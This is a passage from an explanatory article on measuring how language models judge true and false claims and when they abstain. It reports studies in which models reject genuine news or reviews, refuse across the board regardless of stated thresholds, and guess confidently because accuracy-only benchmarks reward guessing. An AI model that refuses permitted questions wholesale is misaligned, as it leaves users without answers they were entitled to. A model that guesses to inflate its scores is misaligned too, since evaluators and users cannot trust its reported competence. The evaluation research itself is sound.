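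But the error rates may vary between models, so people should grade a sample of each model's responses, including some to answerable questions. Another problem is that AbstentionBench's instructions to the grader include whether the model should have abstained. This label comes with a warning that it may be unreliable, but it could still sway the grader towards the expected verdict and make models look more discerning than they are. Hiding the label would remove this risk.

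Some responses don't fit a yes/no grade. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, 29% of responses to users seeking information both affirmed a statement and pushed back against it. Jung and Gonen examined 64 abstentions by hand and found that 17% contained false information about something else. One remedy is to let the model answer freely but require a final line with one of a few fixed verdicts, such as "true", "false" or "I don't know". A program can then read the verdict without a grading model, and the rest of the response can be checked separately for errors.

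### How many items are enough

Model A has an H of 60% and an F of 10%. With 100 claims of each kind, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 0.049, for H and √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 0.030, for F. To convert these to the z scale, the evaluator divides each by the height of the standard normal curve at z(H) or z(F), which gives 0.049/0.386 = 0.127 and 0.030/0.175 = 0.171. The standard error of d′ is then √(0.127² + 0.171²), or 0.21. With 1,000 claims of each kind, it is 0.07.

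| | 95% interval, 100 of each kind | 95% interval, 1,000 of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| H = 60% | 50% to 70% | 57% to 63% |
| F = 10% | 4% to 16% | 8% to 12% |
| d′ = 1.53 | 1.12 to 1.95 | 1.40 to 1.67 |
| c = +0.51 | +0.31 to +0.72 | +0.45 to +0.58 |

A hundred claims of each kind are enough to show that Model A is skeptical, but not to rank it against a model of similar discernment. If the evaluator tests Models A and B on separate sets of claims, their d′ values must differ by about 0.6 to be statistically distinguishable with 100 claims of each kind, and by about 0.2 with 1,000. The evaluator needs about 1,700 of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2. Testing both models on the same claims usually reduces the number needed, because the same claims tend to be difficult for both.

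The precision of d′ depends on the balance of true and false claims as well as the total number. With 2,000 claims, the standard error of Model A's d′ is 0.07 if half are true but 0.13 if only 5% are.

These calculations assume that every claim is independent, but variants and repeats of the same question are not. The 2,685 false statements in *Pushback in a Haystack* come from only 179 original questions, each with three wrong options in five languages. The 9,312 responses in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* come from 194 questions that eight models each answered three times in both forms. Repeating a question shows how consistent a model is, but it adds much less information than a new question would. The evaluator should therefore calculate uncertainty by resampling whole questions, with all their variants and repeats.

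## Measuring how models judge true and false claims

Some language models accept almost every claim, others reject many true ones, and the same model can do either depending on the prompt and the material. Most studies report accuracy or the share of items a model believed, but some also report the separate rates for true and false items needed to calculate d′ and c.

### Real and invented hotel reviews

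In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) asked eight models whether the writers of 200 hotel reviews were lying. Guests had written half of the reviews, and people who had never stayed at the hotels had made up the rest. Each model judged every review under three prompts, giving 4,800 verdicts. One prompt was neutral, one warned that the text might be deceptive, and one stated that half of the texts were deceptive. General knowledge could confirm little in a review, so the test mostly measured whether models could tell from the writing whether it was made up.

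The main measure was truth-bias, the share of all reviews that a model judged truthful. It averaged 59% for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and 71% for the others. Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less inclined than other models to judge a review truthful, but still more inclined than people.

Their figures only partly support this. The averages cover three reasoning models and three others from the same companies. They leave out OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model that judged 88.5% of the reviews truthful, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which judged 42% truthful. Across all eight models, the reasoning models had a slightly higher rate than the others (67% against 64%). In earlier research, people judged 64% of messages truthful under a neutral prompt and 59% when told the true share of lies. The three reasoning models averaged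 72% and 57%, so their rate was higher than people's only under the neutral prompt.

Separate rates for real and fake reviews show more than truth-bias does:

| Model | Prompt | Real reviews believed (H) | Fake reviews believed (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Neutral | 75% | 41% | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| | Might be deceptive | 74% | 25% | 1.32 | +0.02 |
| | Half are deceptive | 74% | 40% | 0.90 | −0.20 |
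| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Neutral | 86% | 47% | 1.16 | −0.50 |
| | Might be deceptive | 39% | 20% | 0.56 | +0.56 |
| | Half are deceptive | 52% | 26% | 0.69 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | Neutral | 99% | 90% | 1.04 | −1.80 |
| | Might be deceptive | 98% | 88% | 0.88 | −1.61 |
| | Half are deceptive | 97% | 73% | 1.27 | −1.25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Neutral | 58% | 48% | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| | Might be deceptive | 53% | 50% | 0.08 | −0.04 |
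| | Half are deceptive | 22% | 21% | 0.03 | +0.79 |

When told that half of the reviews were deceptive, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 79% of the fakes. This was more than any other model caught, and would have ranked it first on a test made only of fake reviews. But it also rejected 78% of the real reviews, so it had almost no discernment.

GPT-4.1 had the opposite problem. Under the neutral prompt, it rejected only 11 reviews and its accuracy was 54.5%, barely better than guessing, while o3, a reasoning model, reached 67%. Yet GPT-4.1's d′ was about as high as o3's, because 10 of the 11 reviews it rejected were fake. Eleven rejections are weak evidence, but GPT-4.1 also had a higher d′ than o3 under the prompt that gave the share of fakes, when it rejected 30. Much of o3's lead in accuracy therefore came from a better-placed cutoff.

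Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cutoff moved the most. It judged 67% of reviews truthful without the warning that a text might be deceptive, and 29% with it. Its d′ also fell, but with 100 reviews of each kind, the drop is only just larger than chance would explain.

Barkett and colleagues call the combination of high belief and poor detection of fakes sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. The term doesn't fit well because none of the prompts indicated what the user believed.

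### Seven theories of lying

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four models the principles of seven theories of deception, one theory at a time. The models judged 700 statements, made up of hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and two sets of interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. In half of the runs, the models also received passages from the research literature on the theory. The study produced 39,200 verdicts.

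Accuracy varied little with the choice of theory, from 51% to 59%. The share of statements judged truthful varied much more, from 32% with the verifiability approach, which looks for details that somebody could check, to 88% with truth-default theory, which holds that people are honest by default. Adding passages from the literature changed little. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a decision rule but no further information about the statement.

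Even the small differences in accuracy are misleading, because 416 of the 700 statements (59.4%) were truthful. A model that labeled every statement truthful would have been more accurate than models using any of the seven theories. Models using truth-default theory had the second-highest accuracy, at 58%, but they accepted 89% of the truthful statements and 87% of the deceptive ones, which gives a d′ of less than 0.1.

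The separation is clearest in the hotel reviews. Without the extra passages, the share of reviews judged truthful ranged from 50% to 98% depending on the theory, and accuracy from 52% to 72%. But d′, calculated from the pooled verdicts of the four models, stayed between about 0.9 and 1.3 for all seven theories.

Bias also varied strongly with the material. Under interpersonal deception theory, which treats lying as an exchange between speaker and listener, the models judged 92% of hotel reviews truthful but only 26% of the statements in one set of cheating interviews, where they also showed no measurable discernment. Bias measured on one collection of texts is therefore a poor predictor of bias on another, even with the same models and instructions.

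### Genuine entertainment news called fake

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* measured how often models reject genuine news stories. Using only the text, four models judged 1,421 entertainment stories and 379 hard-news stories on subjects such as crime and politics, all of them genuine.

| Model | Entertainment called fake | Hard news called fake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
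| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Writing style does not seem to be the main reason the models wrongly called entertainment stories fake. After 50 of these stories were rewritten as hard news, DeepSeek called five fake, the same number as before, while GPT-5.2's count rose from 11 to 16. The rewritten stories were also about 40% shorter, so style was not the only change. The reasons the models gave suggest that the subject matter was the main cause. In about two-thirds of 85 errors, the model treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, entertainment journalism as unreliable, or both.

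DeepSeek did better when the prompt cast it as an expert fact-checker of entertainment news. Of 155 genuine stories that it had called fake twice, it accepted 77 under the new prompt, and it caught about as many fakes as before (54%, compared with 51%). Some of the 77 might have changed anyway, because DeepSeek's verdicts were unstable. When it was given the original prompt again for 249 stories it had rejected, it accepted 94. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the fact-checker prompt corrected three of 33 errors but introduced seven new ones.

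DeepSeek accepted 82.5% of the genuine entertainment stories and 49% of the fake ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about −0.45. It was more skeptical of entertainment than of hard news, but the negative c means it was still biased towards accepting stories as true.

DeepSeek is the only model for which the study reports the share of fake stories caught. Claude and Gemini rejected about 1% of genuine stories, which could mean that they are excellent at judging news or that they call almost everything real.

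### Accuracy on fact-checked claims

Fact-checking studies often report a single accuracy figure, which can hide both refusals and bias. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73%, but declined to classify 43% of the claims. That accuracy must refer only to the claims it classified, which means GPT-4o labelled only about 42% of the whole set correctly. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, had an accuracy of 63% and declined 10% of the claims. If its accuracy was calculated the same way, it labelled about 56% of the set correctly.

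GPT-4o may still have been able to judge more claims correctly than Llama. It would have matched Llama if it had answered the claims it declined and got about a third of them right. The two published numbers aren't enough to tell whether it declined the claims it would have got wrong or was just more cautious.

Studies that report results separately for true and false claims disagree on whether models lean towards belief or doubt. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* cites a 2023 study by Hoes and colleagues in which ChatGPT judged 12,784 fact-checked statements. ChatGPT was 72% accurate overall and more accurate on true claims than on false ones, which suggests a lean towards belief. By contrast, the four models in the previous section that judged news from after their training cutoffs treated 46% of the genuine articles as suspect.

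### How post-training changes the use of a stated base rate

Training also affects where a model puts its cutoff. *Represented but misread* compared six base models, which have only learned to predict text, with their post-trained versions, which developers have trained further to act as assistants. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries. Because the study used the probabilities a model gave to the two answers, it could measure how well the model ranked the texts even if its verdict was the same for all of them.

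Simple classifiers based on word frequencies separated human from AI texts well, but the models' answers were often close to chance. Some were clearly below chance, meaning the model ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. The choice of cutoff can't cause this, because it doesn't affect the ranking. On average, post-training lowered d′ by 0.34.

A pilot test with commercial models shows how much verdicts and rankings can differ. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified at most 16% of AI-written chat messages under any of five prompts. Yet its confidence ratings separated these messages from human ones with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90. Its verdicts made it seem almost unable to detect AI writing, mainly because its cutoff for calling a message AI-written was so strict.

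As described earlier, changing the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved c much more than d′. In the 14 of 72 comparisons where the model's answers varied enough to register a shift in its cutoff, c moved reliably every time, while d′ moved reliably in only three and changed by 0.10 on average. The two measures are therefore separated well but not perfectly, and a difference of 0.1 in d′ between two prompts is not enough to show a change in discernment.

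Post-training greatly changed how strongly models responded to the stated share of AI-written texts. When that share rises from 20% to 80%, the odds that any one text is AI-written rise 16-fold, from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal judge would multiply its odds by 16 for every text. The base models multiplied theirs by 1.2 to 4. Five of the six post-trained models multiplied theirs by about 40 to more than 50,000. The sixth, a version of OLMo 3 trained to reason, responded about as weakly as its base model.

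Some of this increase came from post-trained models giving more extreme odds in general, including when they compared one text with another. The factor also depended on the prompt's wording. For the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, it fell from about 42,000 to about 270 when the prompt named the share of human texts before the share of AI texts. If models react the same way to a stated share of false claims, as GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have done with the hotel reviews, an evaluator who mentions the share may mostly be measuring the reaction to that number.

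### Denial without ignorance

*Represented but misread* also found blanket denial in models that had the information they needed. When asked to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5 called nearly all of them false (c = 2.6 and 3.0, respectively). But a simple classifier using the models' internal states separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly.

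The models made poor use of this information in their answers. OLMo 2 had a d′ of 0.80 and Apertus a d′ of −0.88, so Apertus tended to rank true statements below false ones. This may be because the models answered according to whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the word "not". After the models were trained to imitate example answers, d′ rose to 3.4 for OLMo 2 and to the test's maximum of 4.5 for Apertus.

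However, training does not always help. In the study, adding about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to OLMo 2's training made the model almost perfect at recognising AI-written news of the same kind, but its accuracy on chat messages fell below chance.

### System prompts and refusals

Prompts similarly affect decisions to refuse requests. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) with eight priorities. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm, so a lower c here means more refusals. After allowing for differences between models and in how explicit the prompts were, the priority accounted for 29% of the remaining variation in c but only 8% of that in d′. All 13 models refused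 more readily when told to prioritise refusing unsafe requests than when told to prioritise direct answers. More explicit instructions also increased refusals, without a significant change in d′. The three most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received only 28 to 30 requests each, so their individual results are rough.

### What a model's verdicts do to readers

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested how a model's errors affect people who see its verdicts. More than 2,000 Americans rated 40 political headlines, half of them true, and some also saw fact-checks by an early version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false, but it labeled only three of the 20 true headlines true. It labeled four true headlines false and said it was unsure about the other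 13. Its results on the false headlines alone would have made it look like a good fact-checker.

Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not make participants significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by people did. Participants believed true headlines less when ChatGPT had wrongly labelled them false. They also believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain, perhaps because they expected ChatGPT to recognise a falsehood.

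Current models would probably give better verdicts on the same headlines, but readers may still respond to a wrong or uncertain verdict in much the same way. This is another reason to label "unsure" and "false" separately, since the two verdicts can have opposite effects on readers when a claim is false.

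## Scoring correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know"

When a model may decline a question, the evaluator has to decide how to score an abstention relative to a wrong answer. Accuracy gives both zero, so a model that doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing. OpenAI gives the example of a question about someone's birthday, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right and "I don't know" is certain to score zero. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that guesses gets about three right and 997 wrong, and ranks above a model that answers "I don't know" every time.

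Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that if a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

### The penalty and the threshold

Suppose instead that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, answering earns on average:

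p − L(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means that p must exceed a threshold t:

t = L/(1 + L)

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score for answering when 60% sure | When 80% sure | When 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an unclear input instead of classifying it. Some exams, including India's JEE and formerly the American SAT, also deduct marks for wrong answers.

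An evaluator can get the same threshold without negative marks by giving 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. For any set of marks, the threshold is the abstention mark minus the error mark, divided by the correct mark minus the error mark. An exam that gives 4 points for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error has a threshold of 20%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining.

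SimpleQA's F-score also sets a threshold for guessing, but the threshold depends on the model. A guess raises the F-score on average if its chance of being right exceeds half the model's current F-score. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, which has an F-score of 30%, a guess helps on average if it has a better than 15% chance of being right. The threshold can't exceed 50%, and it is lowest for the weakest models, which have the most reason to abstain.

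### Ten popular benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or worked at OpenAI, argue that models keep guessing partly because developers choose between them by accuracy. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks, drawn from four leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-bench, a model that submits a faulty software patch gets the same mark as one that reports it couldn't find a fix.

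The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, replies that don't help the user solve the problem get a 3 or 4, and fair replies with flaws such as hallucinations get a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer.

The review supports the paper's main practical point that adding a separate hallucination test changes little if developers still compete on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks themselves to change. But the review covered only ten benchmarks, and some rankings, such as Artificial Analysis' index, now give credit for avoiding errors.

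### Stating the rule in the question

One proposal is the open rubric, a question that includes the scoring rules for correct answers, errors and abstentions. For a threshold of 75%, the instructions are to abstain if the model's probability of being correct is below 75%, and an abstention counts as 75% correct. For a threshold of zero, the instructions are to make a best guess and never abstain.

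If the evaluator keeps the penalty secret, a model has to guess how bad an error would be, and a cautious model may lose to a bold one only because it guessed differently. With a stated penalty, the same model can guess freely on one run and hold back on another. (Anyone who copies the wording of OpenAI's 2025 preprint should check the numbers. It pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

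Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model alone with the same model plus a consistency check, in which the model answered twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. When the rubric forbade abstaining, the model instead picked the better of its two answers.

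Each cell below gives the average score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

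The check lowered every model's accuracy (first column), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it, but most of the answers it removed were wrong. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers, which for GPT-5 fell from 44% to 14%, while correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. About four in five of the answers the check withheld were therefore wrong, compared with just under half of all GPT-5's original answers. The check also withheld wrong answers disproportionately for the other three models, and it would have raised all four models' scores at any penalty above about half a point per wrong answer.

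With the rule stated, the check helped every model at every penalty. At L = 0, however, the gains were only one or two points and came from a different procedure, in which the model chose between two attempts instead of abstaining. The check also takes three calls to the model instead of one. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as stylised and not as a controlled comparison of models.

At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct. The models did respond to the stated rule, abstaining more as the threshold rose in all cases but one, but they still abstained too little or on the wrong questions.

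### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

The clearest example in the paper is a pair of smaller OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, first without a stated rule and then with the instruction never to abstain. (These runs are separate from the OpenAI results in the first section, so the figures differ slightly.)

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 16.0% | 20.6% |
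| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Unanswered | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Accuracy when answering | 43.5% | 21.1% |
| Net score at L = 1, per 100 questions | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't correct | 24.8% | 96.7% |
| Accuracy when told to guess | 21.8% | 20.2% |

As in those earlier results, o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but GPT-5-mini does better on every other measure. The last row shows that when both models had to guess, they got nearly the same number right, with GPT-5-mini slightly ahead. Their knowledge was therefore about equal, and their scores differ mainly because of when each model answered instead of saying "I don't know".

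The guessing run also shows whether GPT-5-mini's abstentions were discerning, which could only be estimated in the first section by assuming that the two models were equally knowledgeable. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered another 62% of the questions but gained only 5.8 percentage points of accuracy. About 9% of these additional answers were therefore correct, compared with 43.5% of the answers it gave when it was free to abstain.

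These figures allow a rough estimate of d′ if we treat "could answer correctly when told to guess" as the signal and "chose to answer" as acceptance. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 of the 21.8 questions per hundred that it could get right (H = 73%) and 20.8 of the 78.2 that it couldn't (F = 27%), which gives a d′ of about 1.25 and a c of almost zero. The calculation assumes that a model gets the same questions right in both runs, which is only roughly true. By this estimate, GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions even with a neutral cutoff, because it couldn't answer most of them correctly. The method doesn't work for o4-mini, because it hardly ever abstained.

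GPT-5-mini's judgement about when to answer was useful, but its net score was still −4.8, so at L = 1 a user would have been slightly better off with no answers.

### What a single score mixes together

A score computed at a single penalty for wrong answers still mixes knowledge, discernment and caution. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the score that multiplies the share of questions answered by the accuracy on those questions minus the threshold, t. Dividing by 1 − t converts it to the scale used here. A model can therefore reach the same score by answering many questions with accuracy slightly above the threshold or fewer questions with accuracy well above it.

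Take two invented models and 100 questions:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 25 |
| Wrong | 40 | 5 |
| Unanswered | 0 | 70 |
| Correct when told to guess | 60 | 32 |
| Net score at L = 0 | 60 | 25 |
| Net score at L = 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Net score at L = 3 | −60 | 10 |
| Net score at L = 9 | −300 | −20 |

Models X and Y tie at L = 1. Model X can answer almost twice as many questions correctly, but it never abstains, so we can't tell whether it would recognise its own mistakes. Model Y is good at choosing when to answer, with a d′ of about 2.2 by the method above. A student who wants help with easy homework might prefer X, while a pharmacist would want Y or neither model.

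Real rankings can change just as much. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, re-scored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. Four of them are enough to show the effect:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy when answering | Net score at L = 1 | Net score at L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 47% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 39% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
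| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 44% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 23% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | 0% | None given | 0 | 0 |

At L = 1, o1-preview ranked first of the eight models. At L = 2, it fell to fifth and Claude 3 Sonnet ranked first, although fewer than a quarter of Claude 3 Sonnet's answers were correct. No model reached the 67% threshold at L = 2, so all eight would have scored higher by refusing questions at random. The same was true of most of the models first tested on AA-Omniscience.

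Every table of penalised scores should include a row for always abstaining, because a model beats that row only if its accuracy when answering exceeds the threshold. Terven and colleagues, for example, trained a component to decide which of a model's answers to release. On NQ-Open, one of their two datasets, it scored better than a simpler filter but still worse than always abstaining.

The score for answering every question is also worth reporting, and the evaluator can calculate it from the run at L = 0. For GPT-5-mini at L = 1, this score is −54.9. By choosing when to answer, the model scored about 50 points higher than that, but still slightly lower than it would have by always saying "I don't know".

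Evaluators should also use several penalties. Ravikumar recommends publishing results for a range of them so that readers can find the ranking that fits how much wrong answers matter to them. Re-scoring one set of answers at each penalty requires no new answers, but it adds no information beyond the numbers of correct, wrong and missing answers. To learn whether a model can adjust its caution, the evaluator has to tell the model the penalty and rerun the questions for each one. Penalties of L = 0, 1, 3 and 9 are a reasonable set, since L = 0 measures knowledge with as little abstention as possible.

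Very high penalties for wrong answers require answer keys with very few errors. Ravikumar cites a review that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark. If a perfect model were marked wrong on each of those questions, its score at L = 9 would be about 0.35 instead of 1.

### Whether models follow the stated penalty

A model that abstains often under an open rubric may be following the rule or just reacting to the mention of abstaining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the two using 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts only stated the rule, while others also told the model to reply with its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

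| Prompt | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect, but the threshold had almost none. The models abstained on 92% of questions at a threshold of 90%, and just as often at 50%, even though they got between 35% and 61% of questions right when told to guess. This looks much more like blanket refusal than obedience to the threshold, though the result at 90% alone could be mistaken for excellent obedience. Abstention rates above 90% left little room for a further rise, but in four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions, raising the threshold added at most 3.4 percentage points.

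Moon also showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct and asked whether to give it. The 12 versions averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule perfectly. So poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this exercise, yet a higher threshold barely changed how often they withheld their own answers.

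The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, so the failure may be mostly limited to small models. But larger models don't reliably follow the threshold either. Moon cites a study in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models with stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer, the largest of which implies a threshold of 99%. Moon counts it among the studies in which stated penalties or thresholds had only a partial effect on how often models abstained.

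An evaluator can test whether a model follows a stated confidence threshold without knowing how confident the model is. If it declines a question at a threshold of 50% and then answers it at 90%, it can't be applying the rule to a fixed estimate of its chance of being right. One of Moon's models made such inconsistent choices on 40% of the questions. Some of the inconsistency could come from noise, or from the stated threshold changing the model's estimate, but at that rate the abstentions are weak evidence of how the model responds to stakes.

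The wording of the rule also affects how often the model abstains. At a threshold of 75%, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. An instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know" but set no threshold produced a rate of 55%. The evaluator should therefore keep the wording identical across penalties and change only the numbers.

### Objections to penalty scoring

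Users almost never tell a chatbot how bad a mistake would be, so questions without a stated scoring rule are closer to real use, as Kalai and colleagues accept. An evaluator can run tests both with and without a rule. The run without a rule shows what users will get by default, and the evaluator can score it at whatever penalty suits the intended use. The runs with a rule show whether a developer could change that default with an instruction. An instruction clearly changed GPT-5-mini's default in one direction, since its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% when it was told to guess.

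No single penalty suits every use, because some wrong answers do more harm than others. An invented weight limit for a lift could kill someone, whereas an invented expansion of an acronym is a nuisance. This is a good reason to distrust a ranking at a single penalty, and it is why Ravikumar wants a range. People who deploy a model can also calculate the penalty from the confidence they need. If a pharmacy would act on an answer only when it is at least 95% likely to be right, the matching penalty is 0.95/0.05, or 19.

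Hedged answers are harder to score. "I'd guess 1912, but I'm not certain" is partly an answer and partly an abstention, and how the grader classifies such replies can decide the result. For one of Moon's models, a grader that judged the whole reply counted 20% of responses as abstentions, while a rule that looked for an explicit statement in the first sentence counted 1%. For short questions, the fixed final line described in the section on test sets mostly solves this, because the model has to give either an answer or "I don't know". Evaluators can also ask for a probability and score that, as the next section describes. There is no comparable fix for long answers and conversations, and Ravikumar limits the proposal to questions with discrete answers.

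Users may dislike being told "I don't know", and a developer whose model says it often could lose them to a more confident rival. WildBench's grading instructions reflect something like this preference. Kalai and colleagues did not measure what users want, so the size of the effect is an open question. If the effect is real, the formula can include it by deducting A points for an abstention, which makes the threshold (L − A)/(1 + L). With L = 3 and A = 0.5, the threshold falls from 75% to 62.5%, so the model should answer somewhat more often but still not guess blindly. A would be lower if the model, when abstaining, also told users what it does know or where to look.

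Ravikumar raises a related worry that some groups of users may receive more abstentions than others. A model that knows less medicine in Swahili than in English should decline more questions in Swahili, and a penalty for wrong answers rewards it for doing so. The overall score hides this difference, as well as the worse case where a model declines Swahili questions it could have answered. Ravikumar recommends reporting how often the model abstains and how accurate it is when it answers for each group, using questions of equal difficulty.

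## Using confidence to compare models at every level of caution

Each penalty in the previous section tests a model at one level of caution. If the evaluator collects an answer and a confidence score for every question, a single run shows how the model would do at every level. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence, withholds them one at a time starting with the lowest, and records the error rate among the remaining answers after each step. Plotting that rate against coverage, the share of questions answered, gives a risk-coverage curve.

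The model has to answer every question, including those it would normally decline, because nobody can grade an answer it never gave.

### Ten answers in order of confidence

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right.

| Confidence | Result | Coverage if the model stops here | Wrong answers so far | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 95% | Right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
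| 90% | Right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 85% | Wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 80% | Right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 70% | Right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 60% | Wrong | 70% | 2 | 29% |
| 55% | Right | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 40% | Wrong | 90% | 3 | 33% |
| 30% | Wrong | 100% | 4 | 40% |

The last two columns give the curve. The model gets 40% wrong if it answers every question and 20% wrong if it answers only the half it is most confident about. The left end of a curve always depends on few answers. With 1,000 questions, coverage of 5% leaves 50 answers, so one mistake changes the error rate by two percentage points.

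The same ten answers also give an area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The wrong answer at 85% confidence ranks below three right ones, the one at 60% ranks below five, and the other two rank below all six. So 20 of the 24 pairs are correctly ordered, and the AUC is 0.83. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair, as Terven and colleagues specify.

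Another model might also get six of the ten right but report 60% confidence every time. Every pair is tied, so its AUC is 0.5. The evaluator can only withhold its answers at random, so the expected error rate is 40% at any coverage and the curve is flat.

Its best policy under a penalty is therefore to answer either everything or nothing. At L = 1 it should answer everything, for a score of 2, and at L = 3 nothing, for a score of 0. With the best cutoffs, the model in the table could score 4 at L = 1 by giving its six most confident answers, and 3 at L = 3 by giving its three most confident.

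### Knowledge, discernment and calibration

These two models have equal knowledge, since both are right 60% of the time. They differ in discernment, here meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and in calibration, meaning how well the stated confidence matches actual accuracy. The model that always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated. The more discerning model is overconfident, because its confidence averages 70%. Subtracting 10 points from each of its confidences would remove most of that excess without changing the order of the answers, so the curve and the AUC would stay the same.

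The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The evaluator groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. A model can get a perfect score by always stating its average accuracy, so this measure alone cannot detect discernment. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, illustrates this with two hypothetical models, for which the other measures are easy to work out:

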